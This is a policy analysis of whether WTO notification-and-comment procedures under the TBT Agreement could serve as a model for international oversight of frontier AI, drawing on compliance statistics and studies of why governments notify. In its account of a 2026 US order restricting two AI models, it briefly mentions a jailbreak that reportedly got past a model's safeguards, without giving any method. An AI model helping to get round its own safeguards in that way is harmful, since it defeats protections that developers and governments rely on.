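# Could an international notification-and-comment system work for frontier AI?

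## How notification and comment works, and what it would mean for AI

Notification and comment is a procedure in which a government announces a plan while it can still change it and gives others time to object. American agencies have done this domestically since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The largest international version belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members have had to send one another advance notice of many product rules, such as safety standards, labels and energy limits, since 1995. Members sent a record 5,206 of these notices in one recent year, more than half of all their WTO notifications, according to an annual review that Business and Maritime West Africa republished.

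Notification and comment matters for AI in late 2026 because of two events that year, both reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). In June, the US government cut foreigners off from two of the most capable AI models on the same day it told their developer. In September, the leaders of 21 countries called for joint oversight of such models without the US or China. Also in September, the US and China agreed to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a route for rapid warnings, according to *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes).

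### One product rule, from draft to follow-up notice

The duties come from the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, or TBT Agreement, which covers two kinds of government act. A technical regulation is a mandatory rule about a product's characteristics or how it is made. A conformity assessment procedure is the testing, inspection or certification a regulator uses to check that products meet the rule. Article 2.9 covers regulations and Article 5.6 covers assessment procedures in nearly identical words, so what follows about regulations applies to assessment procedures too. A separate treaty, the SPS Agreement, covers food safety, animal health and plant health rules. It imposes nearly the same duties to give early notice and allow reasonable time for comments, with an exception for urgent health problems.

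Switzerland went through the whole procedure when it decided to tighten minimum energy performance standards for various appliances. *Commenting on a TBT Notification* (2024), a WTO Secretariat guide for officials who handle notices, uses this case as its example.

A government in Switzerland's position first has to settle whether it must give notice. Article 2.9 requires notice only if the rule may have a significant effect on other members' trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from it. A government that faithfully copies an international standard therefore doesn't have to give advance notice, however much trade the rule affects. Members can still do so voluntarily, and in November 2026 the TBT Committee, the WTO body that receives these notices, adopted guidelines on voluntary notices, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical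 Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Article 3.2 extends the duty to governments one level below the national government. A California rule is covered, unless its technical content is substantially the same as that of a national rule the US has already notified.

Where both conditions hold, the government must do four things:

- publish an early notice that it proposes the regulation, so that interested parties abroad can learn of it (2.9.1);
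- notify other members through the Secretariat of the products covered, the objective and the rationale, at a stage "when amendments can still be introduced and comments taken into account" (2.9.2);
- hand over the draft on request and, where possible, point out where it departs from international standards (2.9.3);
- give all members reasonable time to comment in writing, discuss the comments if asked, and take the comments and discussions into account (2.9.4).

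The treaty does not specify a number of days here. A government must consider the comments it receives, but it can reject all of them and still comply.

The WTO Secretariat in Geneva records the notice in a central registry, has it translated, and circulates it in English, French and Spanish. It also posts the notice on ePing, a public alert service that exporters and officials can set to follow particular products or markets. The draft law usually stays in the language of the country that wrote it. Developed countries must translate it on request, but the comment period keeps running while they do, so the WTO guide advises commenters to arrange a translation promptly.

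Each government then has to find out whether anyone in the country has comments. Every member runs an enquiry point, an office that answers questions from abroad and normally handles comments in both directions. Estonia's is the standards body EVS, which lists incoming notices on its website, such as those on Australian car rules, and gives domestic readers 40 days to respond, according to EVS's *TBT notifications*. That leaves perhaps 20 days of a normal comment period to turn a manufacturer's complaint into an official position.

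The normal comment period is 60 days. The TBT Committee has recommended this as a minimum, urged members to allow 90 days if they can, and asked rich countries in particular to go beyond 60 so that poorer ones have a chance to respond. The equivalent committee under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's forerunner, had recommended six weeks, according to an old document in the WTO archive. *Transparency obligations under the TBT* (Prevost 2013) explains that the TBT Committee consists of all WTO members and decides by consensus, so even a recommendation needs every member's acquiescence. A recommendation is still weaker than treaty text. A government that allows 30 days has ignored the Committee's advice, but whether it has also broken Article 2.9.4 depends on what counts as "reasonable" for that product.

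A comment can be a question, an objection or replacement wording. The guide advises commenters to say what outcome they want and estimate the effect on trade. Each government should send a single comment, because two ministries writing separately tend to contradict each other. Anyone who needs more time should ask well before the deadline, give a reason and propose a new date. The notifying government doesn't have to agree, but if it does, it should tell everyone, so that the extension applies to every country. The Committee also included this point in guidance described in Mercojuris' *Los miembros examinan normas sobre tecnologia, abordan 70 preocupaciones comerciales*. The regulator doesn't have to consider comments that arrive late without an extension.

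Two members commented on the Swiss draft. The enquiry point should normally acknowledge a comment within about five working days and pass it to the regulator, who writes the substance of the answer. The commenter can expect a reply no later than when the government releases or adopts the next version of the rule. Switzerland answered both members in writing. They hadn't posted their comments on ePing, so Switzerland didn't post its replies there either, and the exchange stayed private.

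A commenter who gets no answer, or a poor one, can write again, seek bilateral talks, or raise a specific trade concern, which is a complaint on the TBT Committee's agenda that stops short of a legal dispute. The Committee cannot strike down a rule, but it can make a regulator's government explain itself to its trading partners at repeated meetings. The Committee took up 79 of these concerns at its 100th meeting, on 10 to 13 November 2026. According to the WTO, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada reported progress on one long-running concern, Indonesia's law on halal product certification.

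Once the government adopts the rule, it must publish the text promptly (Article 2.11) and leave a reasonable interval before the rule takes effect, so that foreign producers can adapt (Article 2.12). The Committee interprets "reasonable" as normally six months. This interval is the closest the TBT Agreement comes to a standstill, a set period that must pass before a notified measure can take effect. It is a weak standstill because it doesn't suspend the rule while anyone reviews the objections.

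The last step is a follow-up notice, which the WTO calls an addendum. Switzerland's addendum explained how the country had considered the comments in the final phase of the legislative process, summarised the amendments and pointed to the final text. An outsider trying to find out whether foreign comments changed Swiss appliance law has little other evidence.

### The emergency exception

All of this takes months, so Article 2.10 makes an exception for urgent problems, actual or threatened, of national security, safety, health or the environment. A government that faces one may skip whichever of the Article 2.9 steps "it finds necessary" to skip. Article 5.7 makes the same exception for testing procedures. The six-month interval does not apply in urgent cases either.

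When the government adopts the measure, it must still notify other members immediately and state the nature of the urgent problem. It must also supply the text on request, let other members comment, discuss their comments and take them into account. The exception therefore moves the comment round to after adoption, when the rule is already in force and the regulator has publicly committed to it.

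For AI, this exception could easily become the main route. It covers threatened problems as well as actual ones, it includes national security, and the government itself makes the first judgment about which steps to drop. A lawyer could probably argue that almost any serious restriction on a frontier model (a model among the most capable of its time) qualifies.

The American order of June 2026 gives some idea of how this would go. On 12 June, the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security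 concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, and argued that this one exposed nothing that rival public models couldn't also find.

The European Commission objected two days later, saying that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after an 18-day outage (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). A normal 60-day comment period would have lasted more than three times as long as the measure.

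The TBT Agreement probably didn't cover the order, which restricted who could use a model and set no characteristics for a product. Rasser points out that lawyers haven't settled whether a foreigner who types a question into a model on American servers receives an "export" under US law. If a similar duty had applied, Washington could have invoked the emergency clause and skipped the comment period, and nobody could reasonably have objected if the danger was real. It would still have had to tell other governments immediately what the urgent problem was, but a paragraph would have been enough, and writing it would not have delayed the order. A government with secrets to protect might resist even this, though the treaty requires only a "brief indication" of the problem, which leaves room to be vague.

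### Notice of a rule and notice of an event

The Swiss notice concerned a rule, and several features of the procedure depend on that. A government wrote the text, so there was a draft that others could read and officials could change. Officials knew about the measure before anyone else did, and they controlled the date of adoption, so they could wait for comments before acting.

Switzerland notified the other WTO members of its energy standard, but no government notifies the WTO when a manufacturer brings out a new refrigerator, because the launch is the manufacturer's decision. The ministry may have no power to delay it and may hear of it from the newspapers. Notice of an event like this can still be useful as a warning, but there is no government draft to comment on, and a foreign government that objects may be writing to an office that is unable to act on the objection.

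Discussions of AI involve three kinds of notice, and only the first is notice of a rule. A restriction notice would tell other governments about a planned AI law, ban or export control, so the WTO's experience is directly relevant to it. A release notice would tell governments that a company is about to deploy a frontier model, which in most countries is an act of the company rather than the government. An incident notice would report an unplanned event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused serious harm.

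In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, among others, test its safeguards for thousands of hours in total. At least two governments therefore knew the model was coming, because the company had involved them. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the White House was reportedly close in July 2026 to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Hess adds that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would run, and whether it would be voluntary in practice. If it is, the US government may know a model's release date without being able to change it.

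A release notice therefore has to pass from the company to its home government, and then from that government to others. The WTO record offers some evidence about the second step, such as whether trade ministries file paperwork on time. It offers none about the first, and if the company didn't notify its home government, that government would have nothing to pass on. Treaties on accidents and disease outbreaks are better precedents for the first step, because they also require governments to report things they didn't decide to do.

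If a government required companies to get a licence before launching a frontier model, each launch would depend on an official decision. Officials would control the date of that decision, so other governments could in principle comment before it. Mandatory testing without a licence would not create such a decision for each model. The testing scheme might itself need notifying under Article 5.6, if an AI model counts as a product, but the notice would describe the scheme rather than the individual models tested, just as Switzerland notified a standard for refrigerators rather than each refrigerator.

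Some restrictions are also hard to classify. The June order was a government act, but it had little in common with a draft regulation. It was a letter to one company, sent at the end of what Rasser calls a 24-hour scramble, which started when Amazon researchers reportedly found the jailbreak. Restrictions like this have no drafting stage in which anyone could comment. The WTO's experience is most relevant to AI laws that pass through a legislature or a formal rulemaking, and least relevant to such orders.

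Another problem is that the TBT Agreement covers goods, and an AI service may not count as a "product" under it. The WTO's separate services agreement requires members to notify changes in regulation that significantly affect trade in services (WTO training slides, 2026), but it provides no comment round before the change.

### Four tests of whether notification works

People can mean different things when they say a notification system "works", and a system can do well by one meaning and badly by another. The following sections repeatedly use four tests.

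The first is whether governments give the notices they owe. The WTO measures this with a submission rate, which the training slides define as the number of notices submitted, divided by the number expected, times one hundred. The number submitted is easy to count. The number expected is manageable for one-time notices, which are due when a country joins an agreement, and for periodic ones such as annual reports, though the slides describe even the periodic count as challenging. Product rules belong to a third group, ad hoc notices, which members owe only when they take certain actions. The WTO has no list of every draft regulation in the world, so nobody knows how many of these notices should have arrived. A country that sends few may be hiding its rules or may write few. One partial check is reverse notification, in which the member affected by a measure files the notice itself. A notification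 system for AI would have the same problem with restriction notices. Release notices might be easier to audit because a public launch is hard to hide, but that wouldn't help with models that a company uses only internally.

The second test is whether the notice is on time. A notice is late if it comes after its deadline, or after the government has adopted the measure or put it into effect. Article 2.9.2 requires governments to notify while the text can still change. Except in a real emergency, a notice sent on the day of adoption may count as a submission but be useless for comment. The slides list submission, timeliness, quality and completeness as separate dimensions of compliance, but note that the WTO lacks the database to measure some of this and that only members can judge some of it.

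The third is whether notices change decisions. Showing this takes a draft, a comment, and a final text that was changed in the way the commenter requested. The Swiss case has all three in some form, but because the comments and replies are private, a reader can't tell from the public file which amendments the two foreign governments prompted and which Switzerland would have made anyway. Regulators also have reasons to overstate a trading partner's influence in Geneva, where giving credit is courteous, and to understate it at home, where giving credit may be unwise.

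The fourth is whether notice prevents conflict, which is the hardest to check because a dispute that never happened leaves no record. The Secretariat claims only, in its guide, that commenting "can help avoid concerns that might otherwise escalate". The 79 concerns on the Committee's agenda in November 2026 fit that claim, since members were handling each dispute by talking. They would also fit a system in which governments ignore comments and complaints pile up. To tell which is happening, researchers would have to follow individual complaints over years and see which ended in a changed rule, which went to litigation, and which the complaining government stopped raising.

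## Official records of who notifies and how late

WTO members notify draft product rules more often than anything else. In 2025 they sent a record 5,206 notices to the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee, 55% of everything they sent the WTO that year, according to Business and Maritime West Africa's *WTO TBT Members Mark Two Years of Verification Guidelines, Discuss Trade Concerns* (2026). Seventeen African members sent 46% of the TBT notices. Members are much worse at reporting subsidies. By the end of October 2026, 93 of the 166 members still hadn't filed the report due in June 2025.

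### Draft product rules

The 5,206 notices probably don't represent 5,206 new rules. The WTO's *Overview of Developments in the International Trading Environment* (2025), an annual report by the Director-General, lists 2,718 TBT notices of new measures and 1,789 follow-ups for the year to September 2025. The addendum Switzerland filed for its energy standard is one such follow-up. A government that reports every stage of a rule therefore adds more notices to the total than one that reports only the draft.

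Tanzania sent 232 of the new notices, Kenya 223, Rwanda 214 and China 207, while the United States sent 90 and the European Union 77. Tanzania's higher count doesn't show that it complies better, because it may be writing more product rules, as a country still building up its national standards would. Neighbouring countries that adopt a common standard may each file a notice, whereas one EU notice can cover a rule for 27 countries. Three of the 2,718 notices concerned AI.

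The official compliance table for food, animal and plant health (SPS) rules used to be very coarse. *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (Kwa and Lunenborg, 2019) describes a WTO database that recorded whether each member had an enquiry point and whether it had ever notified an SPS measure, so a country that filed once in the 1990s would have looked the same as one that filed every week. In March 2025 the SPS Committee adopted a plan for a working group on transparency with an initial two-year mandate. According to the WTO, the group may look at how to improve notices, how members comment on them, and how officials should decide whether a measure belongs under the SPS or the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement. It met in March 2026 to consider possible improvements (Bahamas Trade Info's *Members review record SPS trade concerns; group weighs transparency challenges, solutions*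 (2026)).

### Reports that governments owe about themselves

Every WTO member must report its subsidies every two years, and a member that has none must file a "nil" notice. The deadline for the 2025 round was 30 June 2025, and three months later only 30% of members had filed. At the end of April 2026, 100 members had still not filed, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). Six months after that, 73 had filed, only seven more than in April, and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The next report is due in June 2027.

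The committee's chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, contrasted this 44% with a rate of 77% for the 1995 round. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because governments that were late in the 1995 round have had three decades to catch up. But part of the decline is real. As of September 2025, the rate was 70% for the 2013 round and 51% for the 2021 round, even though governments had already had four years to file for the 2021 round.

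Most of the fall since 1995 in the share of members that notify is in nil notices. The share that reported subsidies fell from 51% in 1995 to 43% in 2023, while the share that filed a nil notice, stating that they had none to report, fell from 26% to 8%. Some of the governments that no longer file may have started subsidies they don't want to disclose. In many cases, though, it is more likely that officials don't think an empty form is worth the work of filing.

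Agriculture has a similar problem. Members owe up to five kinds of annual report on farm trade and support. For 1995 to 2023, 2,114 of these reports are missing, about 23% of the number expected. Of those, 1,909 concern domestic support and export subsidies, the two reports that every member owes. As of February 2019, according to Kwa and Lunenborg, 17 members had filed every domestic support report and 31 had never filed one.

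The import licensing agreement asks members to answer a questionnaire every year about how they license imports. The committee's chair reported in June 2026 that 21 members had never answered it and 13 had never filed anything under the agreement. These numbers had barely changed in five years, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Import Licensing Committee Pushes Transparency, Digitalization, and Better Notification Compliance* (2026). Notifications are also missing for customs valuation, the rules for working out what an import is worth. In November 2026, 19 members had not notified their customs laws and 40 had not answered a standard checklist about them, according to the WTO's *Members review customs valuation notifications, launch new work on preshipment inspection* (2026).

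Filing rates tend to be higher where WTO members owe one notice rather than a series. The figures below come from the WTO Director-General's report and the October 2026 subsidies meeting. The first three rows count the EU and its 27 countries as one member, and the last row counts them separately.

| Duty | When members owe it | Filed |
|---|---|---|
| Laws on safeguards (temporary import limits) | Once, or a notice that no such law exists | 128 of 139 members |
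| General rules for deciding which country a product comes from | Once, or a notice that no such rules exist | 118 of 139 members |
| Anti-dumping actions (against imports priced unfairly low), July to December 2024 | Every six months, or once for members with no investigating authority | 112 of 139 members |
| Farm trade and support, 1995 to 2023 | Yearly | 7,268 of 9,382 reports |
| Subsidies, 2025 | Every two years | 73 of 166 members |

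The anti-dumping notification rate is high for a half-yearly requirement, probably because a member with no authority to investigate dumping can file a single notice saying so, which stays valid until it sets one up. Fifty of the 112 had done this. The WTO thinks few, if any, of the 27 members that filed nothing had taken any anti-dumping action. In the second half of 2025, 46 members relied on the one-time notice, 48 reported actions and 16 reported none, according to Freight News' *Members review notifications anti dumping actions*.

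Rich countries miss notifications too. Kwa and Lunenborg wrote in 2019 that "not a single WTO Member is in full compliance" with all its notification duties. The United States, Japan and Canada had skipped several years of the import licensing questionnaire, though the EU had not. The worst gaps were in the notices of regulatory changes that the services agreement requires at least once a year. Between 1995 and early 2018 the United States filed two, in 2000 and 2010, while Albania filed 122. The EU filed none from 2000 to 2012.

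The services record matters more for AI than the record on import licences, since an AI model may count as a service rather than a product. In the year to mid-October 2025, WTO members filed 14 notices under the services duty, and the annual number was down on the previous six years. A separate decision requires members to list, every two years, all their quantitative restrictions (bans, quotas and similar limits) on exports and imports. That would presumably include a ban on exporting AI chips. Kwa and Lunenborg described compliance with this decision as rather low.

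### Why draft rules fare better

Part of the difference is the amount of work. To notify a draft rule, a government fills in a short form and attaches a text that one agency usually already has and that the government intends to publish anyway. No such text exists for a subsidy report, and officials often have to collect figures from several ministries and from state or provincial governments, as *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains.

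The other part is how other countries may use the information. A draft standard for refrigerators usually isn't an admission of anything, and foreign comments might even improve it. Trading partners can learn from a subsidy report how much a government spends on whom, and they may use it in a legal case. The United States and the EU fought over aircraft subsidies for more than a decade, and in 2020 a WTO arbitrator allowed the EU to impose nearly $4 billion in countermeasures. Cases of that size give a finance ministry reason to report late or vaguely.

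A WTO member also loses little by failing to notify. *New Proposal to Strengthen WTO Notification Requirements*, a post on the economic law site IELP Blog, describes what would happen if one member sued another for this. The first stage alone would take at least a year and a half. The winner would get a ruling that the loser should notify in future. If the loser ignored it, the winner could retaliate only up to the value of the trade harm caused by the missing notice, which is hard to prove.

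Fear of self-incrimination can't explain why countries that really have nothing to report fail to file nil notices, or why countries fail to submit customs laws that are normally public already. In May 2026 the United States complained to the Goods Council, the WTO body that oversees the committees on trade in goods, that some members had failed for decades to file even nil notices. Freight News' *Members address current trade tensions, transparency at Goods Council meeting* (2026) also reports that Botswana and Côte d'Ivoire had recently begun to clear their backlogs. Neglect seems a better explanation than concealment in such cases.

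An AI restriction notice would resemble a TBT notice, at least where the restriction goes through a normal drafting process. An incident notice would be closer to a subsidy report. The government would have to get the facts from a company and then tell rival governments that something had gone wrong on its territory. If the WTO pattern holds, states would file a fair number of restriction notices but be slow to file incident notices, the ones other governments would need fastest.

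One weakness of this comparison is that it sets a count against a set of rates. Since nobody knows how many draft rules members should have notified, the 5,206 TBT notices could be nearly all of those required, or half. When a WTO working group listed the notification duties in the goods agreements in 1996, 106 of the 175 were of this ad hoc kind. The WTO's overall submission rate for goods, which rose from 77.6% at the end of 2024 to 78.7% at the end of 2025, covers only one-time and periodic duties. The WTO's largest stream of notices therefore has no compliance rate, which may explain some of its good reputation.

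### What the totals leave out

A foreign government that receives a notice needs to know whether it can still influence the rule. The Director-General's report breaks TBT notices down by country and purpose, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,718 new notices allowed the recommended 60 days for comments, how many came after the notifying government had already adopted the rule, or how many used the emergency exception. Officials could work much of this out from the standard notice form, which has fields for the article the notice falls under, the proposed adoption date and the comment deadline. But they would be relying on the notifying government's own dates, and it can list a date as still to be determined.

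Submission rates also don't show how late reports arrive. Members should normally file their domestic support reports within 90 days of the end of the year covered, and within 120 at most. Canada filed its report for 2014 in May 2018, about three years late. The United States filed its report for 2016 in September 2018, about a year and a half late. In February 2019 the WTO's tables still gave Canada a compliance rate of 87% and the United States 96%, because they count late reports the same as those filed on time. Delays like these are a nuisance with farm statistics, but a notice of a planned AI export ban would be useless if it arrived 18 months late. Under the same counting method, it would still raise the sender's compliance rate.

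A rate also doesn't measure the quality of notices. One sign of quality is how governments respond to questions about them. At the agriculture committee's meeting in November 2026, members raised 191 questions, most of them about notices. One member pointed out that almost a third of the questions from the previous meeting had gone unanswered, according to the WTO's *Members review trade trends for farm products, agricultural policies, discuss food security* (2026). The United States complained similarly in the Goods Council in May that written questions in various committees had waited years for a reply. Another member replied that the United States and the EU had also left questions unanswered.

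In November 2026 the Goods Council agreed to measure some of this. The Secretariat will report yearly on notifications across 18 WTO bodies and 92 requirements, including submission rates and indicators of timeliness, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The Council also asked for changes to the public notifications portal and will discuss further improvements in 2027. Such figures are hard to produce. Even for the existing submission rates, the Secretariat had to reconstruct some of the data from the original documents, according to WTO training slides.

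The timeliness indicators should work well for periodic reports, since anyone can compare a filing date with a fixed deadline. For draft rules, the Secretariat would need to know when each government adopted each rule. If it takes that date from the notice, a government that quietly adopted a rule before filing could still appear to be on time. The decision covers only goods, so it leaves out services notices, where the United States and the EU had some of their largest gaps.

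### The proposal to penalise late notifiers

The United States proposed a decision on notifications ahead of the WTO's ministerial conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017, but members didn't reach consensus. In September 2018 the trade ministers of the United States, the EU and Japan agreed to co-sponsor a proposal, and on 1 November they submitted one with several other members, including Argentina and Costa Rica. *WTO Reform* (Hoda 2023), a working paper for the Indian research institute ICRIER, describes the proposal.

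A member that missed a deadline would have to explain the delay, say when it expected to comply and hand over whatever partial information it had. Any member could file a reverse notification about another's missing notice under any of the agreements covered, including those that didn't already provide for it. If a notice was still missing a year after the deadline, the penalties would begin:

- The member's representatives could not chair WTO bodies.
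- Other members could ignore its questions when the WTO reviewed their trade policies.
- It would pay a supplement on top of its normal contribution to the WTO budget.
- The Secretariat would report on its record to the Goods Council every year, and the matter would also come up at the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences.

After another year, the WTO would label the country an "inactive member" and let its representatives speak in formal meetings only after everyone else. The sponsors borrowed the idea from how the WTO treats members who fall behind on their dues.

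Nine members proposed a revision in April 2019. It kept the penalties but exempted developing countries that lacked capacity and had asked for help, and it let any member have the Secretariat prepare a notice on its behalf. A post on IELP Blog praised the approach because the consequences would follow automatically once a deadline passed, without litigation before a panel. It compared the approach to environmental treaties, which are often written on the assumption that a government in breach may need help rather than punishment.

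Developing countries objected strongly, among them India, Cuba and the African Group. They argued mainly that most governments that fail to notify do so because they can't, and that a fine makes this worse. Kwa and Lunenborg made the case in detail for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The WTO's handbook on notification in the goods area ran to 18 booklets and 821 pages in 1996, and a newer booklet on agriculture alone has 135 pages. A ministry with a few trade officials has to learn all this, collect the data and repeat the exercise every year or two. Kwa and Lunenborg wanted the WTO to adjust the duties to each country's means and offer incentives, and they expected the poorest countries to keep struggling until their institutions improved.

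The critics also noticed that the proposal applied only to goods, even though two of its main sponsors, the United States and the EU, had long gaps in their services notices.

Some evidence supports the capacity argument. By the end of 2024, the least developed countries had submitted 53% of the notices they owed on goods and 40% of the periodic ones, compared with 78% overall for all members. Targeted help can also work. The number of members with overdue notices under the WTO's agreement on customs procedures fell from 36 to 25 between June and November 2025, while the Secretariat was contacting members about these notices, according to the WTO's *Secretariat outreach work on overdue transparency notifications and broken links* (2025). But such help has become scarcer. The WTO trained 31% fewer officials in 2025 than in 2024 and blamed its budget for the difficulty of maintaining its assistance,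 according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Report Highlights Strong Technical Assistance Delivery Despite Funding Constraints in 2025* (2026).

Lack of staff explains other evidence less well. The subsidies committee invited 33 members to a session in November 2026 where Secretariat staff would help them identify their subsidies and draft the notices, but only nine had said they would come. Lack of staff also can't explain why the United States filed only two services notices in more than 20 years. And five of the most active TBT notifiers, Burundi, Malawi, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, are least developed countries. Evidently a poor country can notify in volume when one competent agency is responsible for notifying and already has the drafts. Many governments may lack someone whose job is to collect information from the rest of the government.

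Hoda, who accepts the capacity explanation, judges the record of the top 50 or so trading nations "reasonably satisfactory" and finds most of the shortfall among the least developed countries, small islands and others with little administrative capacity. He would simplify the forms for everyone and let the smallest countries report less often. Counting members can also understate how much trade they represent. In a different WTO exercise, the Director-General asked members for information about their trade measures for the 2025 report, and 71 replied. They were 43% of the membership but accounted for 75% of world imports.

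This distinction matters for AI because only a few countries have companies that build frontier models. A release notice system could work if only those countries' governments filed, and could fail if one of them didn't, whatever the overall filing rate. Lack of capacity would also be a less convincing explanation for their not filing than for Burundi's. Their reasons would more likely be the ones behind missing subsidy reports.

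The sponsors revised their text 12 times. They dropped the fine in an early revision, conceding that it was disproportionate, and by the twelfth they had also dropped every other penalty and the wider use of reverse notification. The twelfth revision kept a working group that would look at simpler forms, among other things, and a standard passage on notification in each member's trade policy review. Members had still not reached consensus on this version when Hoda wrote in November 2023. They disagreed about the trade policy reviews and about whether to include services and intellectual property. The WTO decides by consensus, so the countries most likely to face the penalties could block them. A two-day General Council meeting in 2026 also ended without decisions on proposed reforms (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

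The measurement decision of November 2026 resembles the mildest item on the 2018 list, a yearly report by the Secretariat to the Goods Council. The 2018 version would have identified each late member, but the new report will aggregate the information.

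## Statistical studies of why governments notify

The argument over penalties for late notifiers was partly about what causes lateness, and two statistical studies of the WTO bear on this. *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization* (Karlas and Parízek 2019) examines one-time and regular reports, for which researchers know what was due and can calculate a compliance rate. *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies* (Davis and Li 2023) examines notices of product, food safety, and animal and plant health rules. Nobody knows how many of those notices were due, so the study analyzes changes in the number submitted.

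There are four main explanations, and each makes a different prediction:

- Governments lack administrative capacity. If this is the main obstacle, countries with effective civil services should file most.
- Governments conceal. They skip a notice that would embarrass them or help a rival, so filing should be worst on sensitive subjects.
- Governments copy one another. Filing rates should then cluster among neighbours, even where the neighbours differ in wealth.
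- Governments fear enforcement. Notices should rise when members sue one another and fall when the courts stop working.

A good deal of the evidence fits two of these at once.

### Reports with a known deadline

The WTO has about 170 notification duties. Karlas and Parízek measured how far each member complied with the one-time and regular ones from 1995 to 2014. The best members were well above 80% and the worst below 20%. They tested five explanations for the gap, some about what a government wants from trade policy and others about its institutions, and found support for four. Administrative capacity and membership of international organisations both mattered. Compliance also rose strongly with the size of a country's economy.

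The link between economic size and notification could reflect either capacity or fear of scrutiny. A big economy usually has a big trade ministry, but it also has many trading partners who read its notices and complain when one is missing. Membership of other organisations is just as ambiguous, since it may give officials practice at international paperwork or may go with a foreign ministry that cares what others think.

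Figures for the least developed countries also fit the capacity explanation only in part. According to WTO training slides, these countries had submitted 60% of the one-time notices they owed on goods by the end of 2024, but 40% of the periodic ones. Limited capacity would explain this gap, since a small office would struggle more with a report due every year or two. The missing 40% of one-time notices are harder to explain by workload, because many of these countries have had three decades to send them.

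Concealment is difficult to study at the WTO because researchers cannot count rules that governments hide. The UN Convention against Torture offers a better test. Each party must report on its own police and prisons every four years, and a truthful report may mean admitting abuses. Creamer and Simmons (2015), in *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, found that 30 of the 147 parties in June 2011 had never sent their first report, and that 122 had between one and five periodic reports overdue.

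Some countries fall into both groups, which is why the two figures add up to more than 147.

Yet willingness to admit shortcomings was only part of what decided which countries reported. Countries were more likely to report as more of their neighbours did, and if they had a national human rights institution, which Creamer and Simmons treat as a sign of institutional capacity. Governments with a stronger commitment to human rights also reported more. New democracies reported less often than stable regimes, but their reports scored better on how openly they admitted shortcomings and how well they answered the monitoring committee's earlier criticisms. Creamer and Simmons's score doesn't measure accuracy, but it does distinguish how candid governments were from how often they reported. A count of reports alone would have ranked new democracies near the bottom, despite the higher quality of their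 reports.

In the Czech study *Podávání národních zpráv v rámci lidskoprávních smluv*, Karlas (2019) tested four possible predictors of states' reporting under the main UN human rights treaties from 2005 to 2015: democracy, administrative capacity, membership of international organisations, and how regularly other countries in the region reported. Reporting by other countries in the region was by far the strongest predictor. Karlas also describes an earlier study of four of these treaties from 1996 to 2006, in which LeBlanc, Huibregtse and Meister attributed differences in reporting mainly to capacity.

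So there is good evidence for copying, but neighbours may also behave alike because they share a donor who pays for training or a regional body that writes their rules. Uganda sent fewer than five product and food notices a year in the 1990s and has sent more than 200 a year since 2010, according to Davis and Li. Its neighbours Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania also notify heavily. Some of that may come from shared standards, which researchers using a statistical model could easily mistake for copying.

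For AI, the relevant neighbours would be the few other governments with frontier developers on their territory. In so small a group, one government might set the pattern for the others, either by notifying promptly or by conspicuously failing to notify.

### Countries that watched a dispute

Davis and Li studied whether governments notify more after observing a lawsuit between other WTO members. When one member sues another, others can join as third parties, who are not accused of anything but can sit in on the early consultations and later give their views to the judges. Davis and Li expected third parties to learn what the rules mean and that members enforce them. They acknowledged that the opposite could happen, because lawsuits might reveal how many governments cheat and encourage others to do the same.

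The data contain 78,683 notices that 135 countries sent between January 1995 and September 2022, of which 47,540 were TBT and 31,143 were SPS notices. The main analysis leaves out follow-ups such as addenda, although a separate check on those gave similar results. It also leaves out every WTO member that had never notified, because such members may lack the staff to use the system at all. The findings therefore don't extend to the governments that the capacity explanation is mostly about.

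Comparing third parties with everyone else would be misleading, because countries that join disputes are mostly large, active traders that notify a lot anyway. Comparing each country with its own past would also mislead, because notices were rising nearly everywhere. Davis and Li used a method called difference-in-differences, which makes both comparisons at once:

effect = (change in the joining country's notices) − (average change in similar countries' notices)

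Suppose a country sends 10 notices in the year before it joins a dispute and 15 two years later, while similar countries go from 10 to 12. The joining country would presumably have reached 12 anyway, so the estimated effect is the step from 12 to 15, an increase of 25%. (Davis and Li subtract logarithms of the counts, which is why the answer comes out as a percentage.)

The study used panel matching to choose the similar countries. For each joining country, it took countries with the same record of involvement in disputes over the previous five years, then gave more weight to those that most resembled the joining country in past notices, income, trade, tariffs, votes at the UN, democracy, years in the WTO and quality of government. The match was good on most of these, but poor on tariffs in some of the earlier years.

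The ranges in the table run from the year of the complaint to four years after it.

| Country's role | Notices counted | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Third party for the first time, TBT dispute | TBT | 28.5% to 58.8% more |
| Third party for the first time, SPS dispute | SPS | 31.4% to 59.5% more |
| Third party for the first time, either kind | Both | 52.6% to 77.3% more |
| Third party, counting repeat appearances | Both | 14.6% more in the same year |
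| Complainant | Both | 33.5% more in the same year, then no effect |
| Respondent | Both | No effect |
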